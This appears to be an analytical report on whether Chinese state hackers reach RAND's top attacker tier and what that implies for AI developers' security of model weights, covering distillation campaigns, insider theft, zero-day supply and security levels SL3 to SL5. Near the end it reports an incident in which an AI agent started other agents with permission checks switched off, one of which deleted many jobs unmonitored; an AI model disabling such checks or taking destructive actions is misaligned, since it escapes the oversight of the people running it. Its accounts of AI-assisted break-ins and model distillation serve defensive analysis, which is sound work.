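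AI's effect on China's best operations is harder to judge because the public evidence is biased towards careless use. Anthropic could watch the Claude campaign, Artex sets off alarms, and Bitdefender suspected AI in SilkParasite's code partly because somebody forgot to delete the test functions. A better team would delete them, and then no investigator could tell that AI had helped. So the lack of a published AI-assisted operation as good as BRICKSTORM is weak evidence that none has taken place.

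AI might also help with sabotage, where China has the least experience. Martin mentions leaked technical documents that appear to describe a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure, possibly with AI learning from the exercises. Rehearsal would give operators some of the practice they lack because China has avoided real sabotage, but on a copy of a power grid they could learn only about the parts its builders understood.

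Even a large improvement in Chinese hacking wouldn't necessarily narrow China's gap with the United States, because American services can use AI too and American models are slightly ahead. How well the NSA uses them is secret. If Cary is right about how quickly Chinese hackers adopt new tools, and Neslony is right that the American military organises its hackers badly, China could get more out of its slightly weaker models than the United States gets out of its own.

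## Does China belong in the highest attacker tier used by AI developers?

China can probably mount an operation in the highest of the five attacker tiers that RAND defined for AI developers, although no published Chinese case proves it. China has the people, the money and the infrastructure. The argument is weakest on knowledge, because the top tier requires experts who are years ahead of public knowledge. Whether China would use such an operation against an AI company depends partly on what it could get by easier means.

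### RAND's five tiers

RAND (2024) defined the tiers in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on preventing the theft of AI models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists. The tiers, called operational capacity (OC), sort attacks by the people, time, money and access behind them.

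| Tier | Typical example | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with some professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
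| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100, from a range of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top services | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The same state resources, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades |

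Each tier's figures are upper limits. An operation belongs to a tier if it exceeds the tier below and is at most roughly as capable as the team in that row. Three hundred very good people with $100 million would exceed OC4 and so count as OC5. China would therefore reach the top tier with an operation clearly beyond what a hundred people could do in a year, even if it put fewer than a thousand people on the target.

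RAND's definitions of the five attacker tiers name no country. RAND mentions China, along with the United States and North Korea, when it describes how much states invest in hacking. Two years later, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work from model weights to the techniques developers use to build models. It added six methods of attack but left the five tiers unchanged. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, also from 2026, describes its attackers in nearly the same words RAND uses for its top tier.

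### One country, several tiers

RAND's tiers classify operations, and a service runs operations in several tiers in the same year, so "China is OC5" is shorthand at best. When i-Soon broke into an email inbox for about $10,000, the operation was roughly OC2 by budget. RAND also puts untargeted attacks in OC2 even when a capable group carries them out, so much of QTFY's mass scanning falls in that tier. The BRICKSTORM intrusions look like OC4.

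The same is true of the United States. RAND cites a Washington Post report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. If OC5 covers only the few operations that matter most to a government, nearly all of those 231 must have belonged to lower tiers.

The tiers are also hard for outsiders to apply, because RAND defines them by an operation's inputs, such as labour and skill, and investigators see only the results. Nobody outside China knows how many people worked on BRICKSTORM, for example. The inputs can also point to different tiers. Salt Typhoon's campaign has lasted years and involved at least three companies, so it may well have used more labour than OC4 allows, but its known methods of entry needed little skill. RAND deliberately used a single scale to allow rough comparisons. Its experts agreed less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about the lower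 tiers.

### People and money

RAND estimates, based on remarks by Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, that China has more than 175,000 hackers. The estimate is crude and presumably includes many people like i-Soon's unhappy employees. But an OC5 operation at full strength would need only about 1,000 of them.

There is also some evidence of quality. In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) counted at least 1,190 researchers who look for software flaws at companies that supply the MSS. That is a large pool of one kind of specialist, but an OC5 team would also need people who can recruit agents, get into buildings and understand the target. Any country, including the United States, might struggle to assemble a team of a thousand experts if Neslony is right that only dozens of people in Cyber Command's operational arm can build and adapt tools during an operation.

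Money is less of a constraint. China doesn't publish its spending on hacking, but a billion dollars over several years is small beside an official defence budget of more than $200 billion a year. At i-Soon's average pay of about $1,000 a month, a thousand people would cost $48 million over four years, and even at ten times that pay they would cost less than a billion dollars. RAND adds that a state which already has tools and infrastructure pays much less for each further operation than the full cost of developing them.

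A big budget doesn't prove much, though. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on hacking, apparently each year. North Korea could therefore afford an OC5-sized operation over a few years, but few people would put its hackers in the same class as the NSA.

### Are China's hackers years ahead of the public?

China has spent about a decade making sure that its government hears about software flaws early. In 2017 the Ministry of Public Security stopped Chinese experts from travelling to foreign hacking contests, where competitors win money for breaking into popular products and the makers then fix the flaws. Chinese teams had dominated Pwn2Own, one of the main contests, when their government let them compete, according to SC Magazine's *Stats say Chinese researchers are not deterred by China’s vulnerability law*. The head of the security company 360 said in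 2017 that flaws were strategic resources that "should stay in China". Another company, Beijing Chaitin, said it would now prioritize submitting flaws to a database run by the Ministry of State Security (MSS).

A regulation that took effect in September 2021 went further. It requires any company doing business in China to report a flaw in its products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of finding it. The ministry passes the report to the police and to China's national computer emergency team, which shares flaws with its partners. Cary and Del Rosso found that these include the Beijing office of an MSS bureau and a known PLA contractor. Fixing a flaw often takes longer than two days, so hackers working for the state may learn of it while every user is still exposed. The regulation also bars researchers from publishing a flaw before a fix exists, unless they coordinate with the product's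 owner and the ministry.

The MSS also gets flaws more directly, by requiring 151 partner companies to supply them to its own database. The companies provide at least 1,955 a year, of which at least 141 are critical. Some will be in products that no foreign target uses, but Cary and Del Rosso think the MSS almost certainly evaluates all of them for use in attacks. After hearings in 2022, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission concluded that domestic contests and agreements with universities add to the supply. Recorded Future judges in *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* that China likely has one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws.

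The effect of the 2021 regulation is less clear. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more zero-days in the following year and called this a "likely" result of the regulation, but it had less than a year of data. A group at the Atlantic Council studied the acknowledgments that five large software makers publish with their fixes. It tentatively found that the regulation had not deterred Chinese researchers from reporting flaws to foreign companies, according to SC Magazine. Both findings could be right, because a researcher can report the same flaw to the maker and the state.

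Google's counts of zero-days used in real attacks show how much of this supply reaches operations:

| Who used them | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese groups | 5 | At least 10 |
| North Korean groups | 5 | 0 |
| Russian groups | 3 | At most 5, together with all remaining states |
| South Korean groups | 1 | (in the row above) |
| Spyware companies and their customers | 8 | 15 to 18 |
| Criminals | 5 | 9 |

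The 2024 figures come from CPO Magazine's *Google Threat Intelligence*. Most of the 2025 figures come from *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), and SecurityWeek's *Google* gives the totals for states and spyware companies. The ceiling for Russia and the remaining states is the state total, including three less certain cases, minus China's ten.

China led other states in attributed zero-days in 2025, but the much-quoted doubling in its count followed an unusually quiet year. Charrier and colleagues had attributed 12 zero-days to Chinese groups in 2023, so the count has not risen steadily since the regulation. Google could also link only 42 of the 90 zero-days from 2025 to any user.

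More importantly, these counts are a poor guide to which countries belong in the top tier, OC5. North Korea tied with China in 2024 and the United States isn't on that year's list, so choosing OC5 countries by count would place North Korea above the United States.

The security company VulnCheck identified 20 Chinese groups exploiting known flaws in the first half of 2025, against 11 Russian, nine North Korean and six Iranian groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Third of Exploited Vulnerabilities Weaponized Within a Day of Disclosure*. The number of exploited flaws attributed to Chinese groups fell from nearly 200 in the previous half-year to just over 120. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2025* also records a fall for North Korea, and rises for Russia and Iran. The fall for China could mean that its groups were less active, hid their activity better or attracted fewer reports.

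Cary and Del Rosso compare flaws to raspberries because they go bad so quickly. A steady supply can keep China ahead of the public by weeks or months on many products at once, but even a very good supply isn't the same as expertise years ahead of everyone else. Flame's makers had a deeper lead, since they had worked out cryptography that no academic had published.

A case from the summer of 2026 shows that a Chinese zero-day can fall well short of that standard. In *Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit*, Martin (2026) describes an exploit kit called BlueMoon. At least four groups, most of them linked to Chinese intelligence, used it from late August against American defence contractors, NGOs and governments in South-East Asia. But developers had already fixed the flaw in Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built. Whoever wrote the exploit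 may have studied that fix and attacked Chrome's users before they received it, which takes speed and organisation but no secret knowledge.

The groups also gave up stealth by sharing the kit. The security company Proofpoint detected them and had publicly disclosed their activity by 9 September. Its researcher Mark Kelly was certain that the groups had not developed their exploits separately, because even the variable names matched. According to Charrier and colleagues, the best-resourced groups used to guard their zero-days closely, but Chinese groups more broadly now seem to share exploits quickly.

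The United States acquires exploits differently from China. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) compared the two countries' supplies, drawing on interviews with intelligence officials and senior people at companies that sell hacking tools, among others (Uren, 2025, *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*). According to Risky Bulletin, the United States focuses narrowly on extremely stealthy, reliable exploits, while China acquires them much more broadly. China's approach suits a great many OC4 operations, rather than the few OC5 operations that the American approach suits.

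Collecting flaws widely still turns up some excellent ones, which the state can keep in reserve. UNC3886 seems to have had its vCenter flaw for about a year and a half before VMware fixed it. Google's John Hultquist told Cybersecurity Dive that China's system for developing zero-days includes "industry, academia, and government", which gives it more places to find rare expertise than any single agency has. So China may well have people who are years ahead in some products, but on the public evidence this is the one OC5 criterion it hasn't clearly met.

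### Infrastructure, insiders and physical access

RAND lists legal cover and the interception of communications under both OC4 and OC5, so having them doesn't settle which tier China belongs in. Only OC5 requires infrastructure and access built up over decades. China has some of this. Storm-0558 had been interested in login systems for 14 years by the time it forged Microsoft's tokens, and Salt Typhoon has had access to telecoms networks around the world since at least 2021. The Commission found in 2022 that the PLA could also call on civilian data centres at home and on militias made up of staff from telecoms companies, security firms and universities.

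China has one large disadvantage against American AI developers, in that it can't order them to hand over their model weights as it can with Chinese companies. RAND warns that a company has a much harder time protecting its weights if its own government's intelligence services are willing to use state power against it. To get an American company's weights, China has to break in or find an insider.

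The 20 specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted for RAND treated that second option, human intelligence, as the highest-priority threat to the techniques behind AI models. An employee can give away an important idea in a conversation, and no software will detect it. Weights are much bigger and harder to carry out of the building, but a dishonest employee could still help hackers reach them.

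The best-known case at an AI developer involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. From May 2022 he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal cloud account. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers. He pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop and saved it as PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. He also had a colleague scan his badge at an American office while he was in China building his own AI company. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

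Ding, a single insider with good access, was an OC3 threat by RAND's definitions. The public charges don't allege that an intelligence service recruited or directed him, so the case is weak evidence about the skill of the MSS. It is better evidence about the defences at one of the world's most capable technology companies, where he used simple tricks to take confidential files for about a year.

An older case is better evidence about the MSS. In 2018 US prosecutors alleged that officers of its Jiangsu office had recruited two employees at the Chinese site of a French aerospace company. One infected a company computer with malware supplied by his handler. The other was responsible for IT security at the site, and he warned the officers when the company learned about the malware. If the allegations are true, the MSS was already combining agents and hackers in 2014, as RAND expects of services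 in the top two tiers. But it did so in China, where recruiting and pressuring employees is easiest. It would lack that advantage against an AI developer with no office in China, although it could still reach employees through their travel and families.

RAND's list of methods also includes armed break-ins and military takeover. China is very unlikely to try either at an American data centre in peacetime. A top-tier Chinese operation against an American developer would therefore probably depend on hacking, insiders and suppliers.

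### Would China spend its best operation on an AI company?

If a state runs only a handful of OC5 operations, Beijing has to decide whether to assign its best hackers to an AI developer or to targets such as the American military and Taiwan. AI is a priority for Beijing. The US intelligence agencies concluded in 2025 that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes this judgment and mentions dozens of PLA contracts for systems built on the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. None of this shows that anyone has ordered a theft, and no public case has shown Chinese state hackers taking a leading model's weights.

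Stealing a model makes more economic sense now than when RAND wrote its report. At that time, GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Spending a billion dollars to steal such a model would have made sense only for someone who couldn't train one at any price. American developers now invest billions in training. China is also short of computing power. Just Security cites an estimate that China has 14% of the world's high-end AI capacity, against 74% for the United States. Stealing a model avoids most of the computing needed to create it, because running a model takes far less than training it.

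But China can get some of the same benefit with much less effort through distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax collected more than 13 million of them. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary traffic. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones appeared within hours.

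RAND included distillation in its 2024 list of ways to steal a model, but distillation requires no break-in and nothing like an OC5 budget. If it works well enough, a government has little reason to risk its best hackers. According to Just Security, however, outsiders can hardly measure how much a model gains from distillation, and the gain probably depends on the skill being copied and how well the company uses the data. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. That gap is small enough to make an expensive theft less urgent, although distillation may be one reason it is so small.

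Techniques can leak easily too, because many of the most valuable ideas are short enough to explain in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some are worth more than any single model because a rival can apply them to every model it builds afterwards. China could get such ideas by hiring people or listening to them, and it would try those routes first if it followed Buchanan's principle of conserving sophistication.

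Attackers can distil only models they can query, which rules out the ones that companies keep for internal use. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that China has strong incentives to steal these internal models. If they are much better than the public ones, distilling the public ones is a poor substitute for stealing them.

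Second, a distilled copy may lack the original's hacking ability, which may be what a government's intelligence service most wants. The head of the MSS has complained publicly about Mythos and other American models that are good at hacking. A chatbot company that copies a model by asking it millions of programming questions won't necessarily reproduce that ability.

The third limit is privacy. Anthropic could watch the hackers who used Claude in 2025, and it banned them. An intelligence service with its own copy of the weights could run the model without the developer seeing, and could remove its safeguards. The companies doing the distilling mainly want to catch up commercially, so distillation may be enough for them even if it isn't enough for the MSS.

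An OC5 operation also takes years, while a model stays ahead for only months. A sensible intelligence service would therefore seek lasting access to a developer and take whatever proved valuable, rather than set out to steal a particular model. BRICKSTORM's operators behaved this way at technology companies. If China wants this kind of access to a leading AI developer, it has probably started already, and having easier ways in would not be a reason to stop.

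An AI developer seems likely to be on China's short list of targets, though more because of its unreleased models than its public ones. A company that protects itself better against simple attacks gives China more reason to use resource-intensive ones.

### OC4 or OC5?

There is a reasonable case for placing China no higher than OC4. The skill shown in every publicly known Chinese operation would fit within that tier. RAND says the top states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, which fits what China seems to do. Its contractors, shared exploits and wide collection of vulnerabilities look designed to support many good operations rather than a few perfect ones. A thousand-person operation also needs tight coordination, which the MIVD's findings suggest even a single PLA unit can lack.

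The case against placing China in the highest tier, OC5, relies heavily on the lack of a publicly known Chinese operation at that level. Several national security experts told RAND that the public never learned about the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of. To illustrate with invented numbers, if China had run one OC5 operation a year for ten years, and each had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 35% chance that none did. The lack of a known operation is therefore only weak evidence against a Chinese OC5 capability.

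On the other hand, secrecy can't be evidence for OC5, or every rich country would qualify. The argument has to rest on what China can be shown to have. That includes a large pool of specialists, more than enough money, decades of interest in the systems that matter, and a civilian spy service that prosecutors say was combining agents with hackers more than ten years ago. The BRICKSTORM operators show that at least one Chinese team can work with great care. To exceed OC4, China would have to give a team like that a few hundred colleagues and several years on one target, and nothing obvious would stop it from doing so.

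The MIVD's loosely worded judgment that China is probably level with the United States also slightly supports putting China in the top tier, since nobody would leave the United States out of it.

China therefore most likely belongs in OC5, but perhaps near the bottom of it. The United States and its allies have shown work nearer the top, such as Stuxnet and Flame. The difference is mostly secret knowledge, and it would matter most to a developer that had fixed all its ordinary weaknesses, which few companies have done. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts rated several methods, including using exposed passwords and exploiting badly configured systems, as feasible even for amateurs.

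The carelessness of the average Chinese group has little bearing on whether China belongs in OC5, the highest tier. OC5 covers a handful of operations, and QTFY's domain names are not evidence of how skilled the people China would choose for those operations are. The careless groups do show that most Chinese attacks on an AI developer will come from lower tiers, and that a competent security team should catch a good share of them.

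That carelessness isn't very reassuring, because QTFY still got into three Energy Department laboratories. Carelessness helps an AI developer only if it exposes the hackers before they finish stealing the model weights, rather than revealing who they were afterward.

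## What changes for an AI developer if China is treated as a top-tier attacker?

Little changes at first. The leading American developers probably couldn't stop a standard operation by a good state service (OC4), so they have to fix the same weaknesses whether or not China can also mount a top-tier one (OC5). China's rating matters later, when a developer decides whether to stop at the second-highest level of protection or go on to the highest. It already matters for data centres and chips, because companies plan them years ahead and can't easily change them afterwards.

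### What each security level has to withstand

RAND's 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that match its five tiers of attack. SL3 should probably stop crime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 should probably stop most standard operations by leading state services. Nevo and colleagues are more cautious about SL5, at which a developer could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the best services.

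The practical differences follow largely from what a defender has to assume about each attacker, roughly like this:

| Level | Attack it should stop | What the defender has to assume | What that means in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Ten professionals for several months, or one insider | Any one employee, password or laptop may fail | Few people can reach the weights, and nobody can do so alone |
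| SL4 | A hundred professionals for a year | The attackers have zero-days and may already be in the office network | The weights stay on separate, closely watched machines with few ways out |
| SL5 | Up to a thousand experts for several years | Suppliers, chips and buildings may be compromised too | Isolated networks, and hardware that runs a model without letting anyone copy it |

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists ten controls that Anthropic uses to protect its model weights. Two people must approve any access to the weights. Staff need physical security keys, and those with powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Machines run only approved software, and the company limits how much data can leave its network. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders can't judge how well they work. Anthropic's policy page (2026)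 also includes plans from 2024 that describe planting fake weights to catch intruders and sweeping its offices for listening devices.

One such control is a limit on outgoing data, which slows theft. A model made up of a trillion two-byte numbers takes up two terabytes. An intruder could send that out in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but would need about six months if the company allowed only one megabit per second. The BRICKSTORM operators typically stayed hidden for longer than that, so an equally patient intruder could still finish. The limit gives defenders more time to notice the theft, but this helps only if somebody is looking. A company also can't set the limit very low on machines that serve millions of customers.

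Against the strongest attackers, Nevo and colleagues recommend physical limits on bandwidth, completely isolated networks for training and research, and new hardware that protects the weights even while the model is running. They thought this might take about five years. In TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (April 2025), Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the report it covered, warned that developers could end up with dozens of sites that nobody can bring up to the required standard. He and his co-author thought even the most advanced data centres then under construction were probably vulnerable to theft and to cheap sabotage that could disable them for months.

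Slower research may be a bigger problem for the developer than the added expense. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at Anthropic and OpenAI, says that better protection would require isolated systems, stricter control of suppliers and less access for employees. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that these measures could slow the development of models. AI researchers constantly download other people's code, move data between clusters and look inside their models. On an isolated network, somebody has to check everything that comes in, and a researcher who can't access the weights directly needs an approved tool for each new kind of experiment.

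### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The fullest retelling, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Rosen said on the record that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against China. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

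Anthropic disputed the Financial Times's description of the reviews, saying RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a fair objection, since an outsider might miss good controls that a company keeps secret, but an outsider might also miss weaknesses in those controls, including any described in the parts of its own report that Anthropic redacted.

The objection matters less for China, because Anthropic's own account already rules out SL4. In its August risk report, the company said that its protections do not cover state attackers who use new chains of zero-days, and that no frontier developer's protections do. The two sides therefore seem to disagree about whether Anthropic is at SL3 or slightly below it, and a standard operation by a leading state service would probably succeed in either case.

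Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks AI developers' spending on security doesn't match how they talk about risk. She told the Financial Times that they "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to".

The companies also have more to protect than when RAND wrote its report. Faisal notes that on 2 December the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A foreign service that stole such a discovery might be able to read messages it had collected years earlier. The discovery might also fit in a short document, so a limit on outgoing data would hardly delay its theft. A developer with such secrets is a more likely target for one of China's few top-priority operations.

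### What Anthropic promises, and what it leaves out

Anthropic's own standard has a confusingly similar name, ASL-3. It covers criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies and state hackers who stick to known methods, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-day chains. On paper, it covers the known methods Salt Typhoon used to get in, but not zero-days like those QTFY used. Even a careless group can therefore fall outside the standard if it gets a good enough exploit.

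Anthropic has widened the exclusion for insiders in its security commitments. Until May 2025 it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It then changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it matters to anyone worried about the MSS, because an intelligence agency would try to get an employee to work for it. Anthropic may simply have been acknowledging the limits of what it could do.

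Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. SL4 appears only in the industry recommendations. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could significantly help experts make new biological or chemical weapons, or greatly accelerate research in fields such as AI. It says it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally. Its summaries of the later revisions, up to May 2026, mention no change to the SL4 recommendation.

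For the research models, Anthropic wants developers to show that stealing the weights would not make even teams backed by "top-tier states" much more likely to cause a catastrophe. But by RAND's definitions, SL4 stops standard state operations, not top-priority ones (OC5). If China can mount an OC5 operation, a developer could reach SL4 and still miss Anthropic's goal. The policy ties the requirement to the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime, which points to SL5 for a company that rates China as OC5.

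Anthropic's plan for such models includes security research it calls "moonshot R&D", aimed at the world's best-resourced attackers. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the company had begun two such projects by April. It also wants to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

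Its reason for not promising more is that a developer who slows down alone may let less careful ones set the pace. This argument has some force because anyone can already download GLM-5.3, the Chinese rival to Mythos that Ahmed described, so locking up Mythos does less good than it would have in the spring. The argument is weaker for unreleased models well ahead of anything public, because the developer's own security largely determines who gets them.

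### Break-ins that needed no state

Attackers much weaker than the MSS have recently got inside both companies. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet reported that month that Anthropic had confirmed a limited intrusion. Anthropic said the intruders had seen some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for outside testers. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

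If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its office systems and its models held. The break-in is still bad news, because a foreign service could use salary records and private messages to identify employees who are unhappy or short of money, and then approach them. Cathedral needed nothing like a state's resources, so the break-in is evidence about Anthropic's outer defences, but only weak evidence of how the company would fare against China's best hackers.

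A month earlier, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They did it as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). Such programmes invite attacks so that a company can fix its flaws before a real enemy finds them, and a successful break-in is partly a sign that the programme works.

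Suppliers are also a risk. In spring 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key, which let them use Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. It contained the problem within 90 minutes, and nobody reached the weights. But a spy who mainly wants to use a model may not need to steal its weights, and would take care to avoid being reported.

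The most worrying incident for a defender began when an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody was monitoring these agents, so staff noticed only because the jobs were gone. A competent intruder would not delete anything, and so could go unnoticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely block a repeat, but its automated monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or every use of sensitive machines.

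### Does the dispute over OC4 and OC5 matter yet?

A table with invented numbers illustrates why the dispute matters little now. It gives the chance that one serious attempt to steal the weights succeeds. In the last column, half the attempts are OC4 and half OC5.

| Developer's level | Against OC4 | Against OC5 | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 80% | 95% | 87.5% |
| SL4 | 20% | 80% | 50% |
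| SL5 | 5% | 30% | 17.5% |

If China can mount only OC4 operations, moving from SL3 to SL4 cuts the chance of theft by 60 percentage points. If half the attempts are OC5, the same move cuts it by 37.5 points. Moving from SL4 to SL5 cuts it by a further 15 points in the first case and 32.5 in the second. So both sides of the dispute should want SL4, and they disagree mainly about whether SL5 is worth its much higher price.

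Most Chinese attempts will come from tiers below OC5, so SL4 should gain a developer more than the 15 points it would gain if every attempt were OC5. SL4 is also a step toward isolating the weights completely, since a developer can hardly do that before it knows where all the copies are and who can reach them.

A developer that thinks OC5 is likely should start now on the parts of SL5 that take longest, such as building design, custom hardware and supplier vetting. A company that finishes SL4 in two years and only then begins designing secure hardware may need another five. By then China might have had seven years in which a top-priority operation would probably succeed. The developer can put off cheaper measures that would take only months to introduce.

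### The costs of getting the rating wrong

Overrating China wastes money and slows research. If the extra security slowed a developer by 10%, the developer would lose about 2.4 months of progress over two years. A complete theft of the leading model might wipe out the American lead of about seven months at once. On these crude assumptions, the security is worth the delay if it prevents a theft that otherwise had at least a 34% chance of happening. With a 5% slowdown, the break-even chance would be 17%.

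The calculation omits factors that could make a theft less or more serious. A thief still needs enough computing power to run the model and skilled people to build on it, so he may not gain the full seven months. But an intruder with lasting access could steal every new model. The calculation also omits the harm that a state or its customers could do with a model that has no safeguards, which is the main reason Anthropic gives for protecting weights.

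Overrating China can also make a security team fatalistic. If the team believes Chinese hackers can get into anything, it may conclude that more effort is pointless or that a breach wouldn't be its fault. The record of Chinese operations doesn't support this. Ordinary patching was enough to keep QTFY out of NASA, and a developer can block a large share of Chinese attempts without reaching SL5.

Underrating China is a more serious mistake than overrating it, because a developer can relax excessive security later but can't take back a stolen copy of a model. A developer that underrates China is also less likely to notice a theft. It might go on releasing models and making safety plans for years on the false assumption that it alone controls the weights.

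The risk of weight theft may grow as developers block other ways of accessing or copying their models. Anthropic now has a smaller model rewrite some of what its Fable 5 model produces between steps of a task, because the original wording is useful to anyone training a copy. In Anthropic's tests, these defences clearly reduced what a copy gained in coding and hacking, though the company says they are "not yet highly robust". It expects stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation to make stealing the weights more attractive. Anthropic therefore has to improve weight security while it makes distillation harder.

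### Does SL5 require the government?

Rosen wants the US government more involved, because companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. Some people go further and argue that no company can reach SL5 without such help. They reason that OC5 attackers are defined as having expertise years ahead of anything public, so a company can't test its defences against methods it has never heard of. An intelligence agency may know some of those methods or use them itself. Agencies are also better placed to learn that a foreign service has approached an employee or tampered with a shipment of chips.

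There are good objections to involving American agencies, though. The NSA and the CIA have both lost hacking tools, and the recent Artex breaches reached an intelligence system that the CIA uses. Agencies that look for software flaws may want to keep them secret for their own operations instead of telling a developer how to fix them. Giving more officials access would also give the MSS more people to recruit. And some developers may want protection from the US government as well as the Chinese government, which becomes much harder if American agencies help design their security.

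Neuberger's complaint suggests a more practical objection, that waiting for the government can become an excuse. Companies don't need classified intelligence to reduce the number of people who can reach the weights or to monitor every employee on a sensitive cluster. They can finish SL3 and probably most of SL4 by themselves.

The argument for government help is much stronger for SL5, but the help could be fairly narrow. Agencies could warn developers about particular threats, vet staff in the most sensitive jobs and test the systems by attacking them, without keeping a copy of the weights or having permanent access to them. The tests would be especially useful because a team that knows how the best services work could show a developer whether its supposed SL5 system would stop those services.
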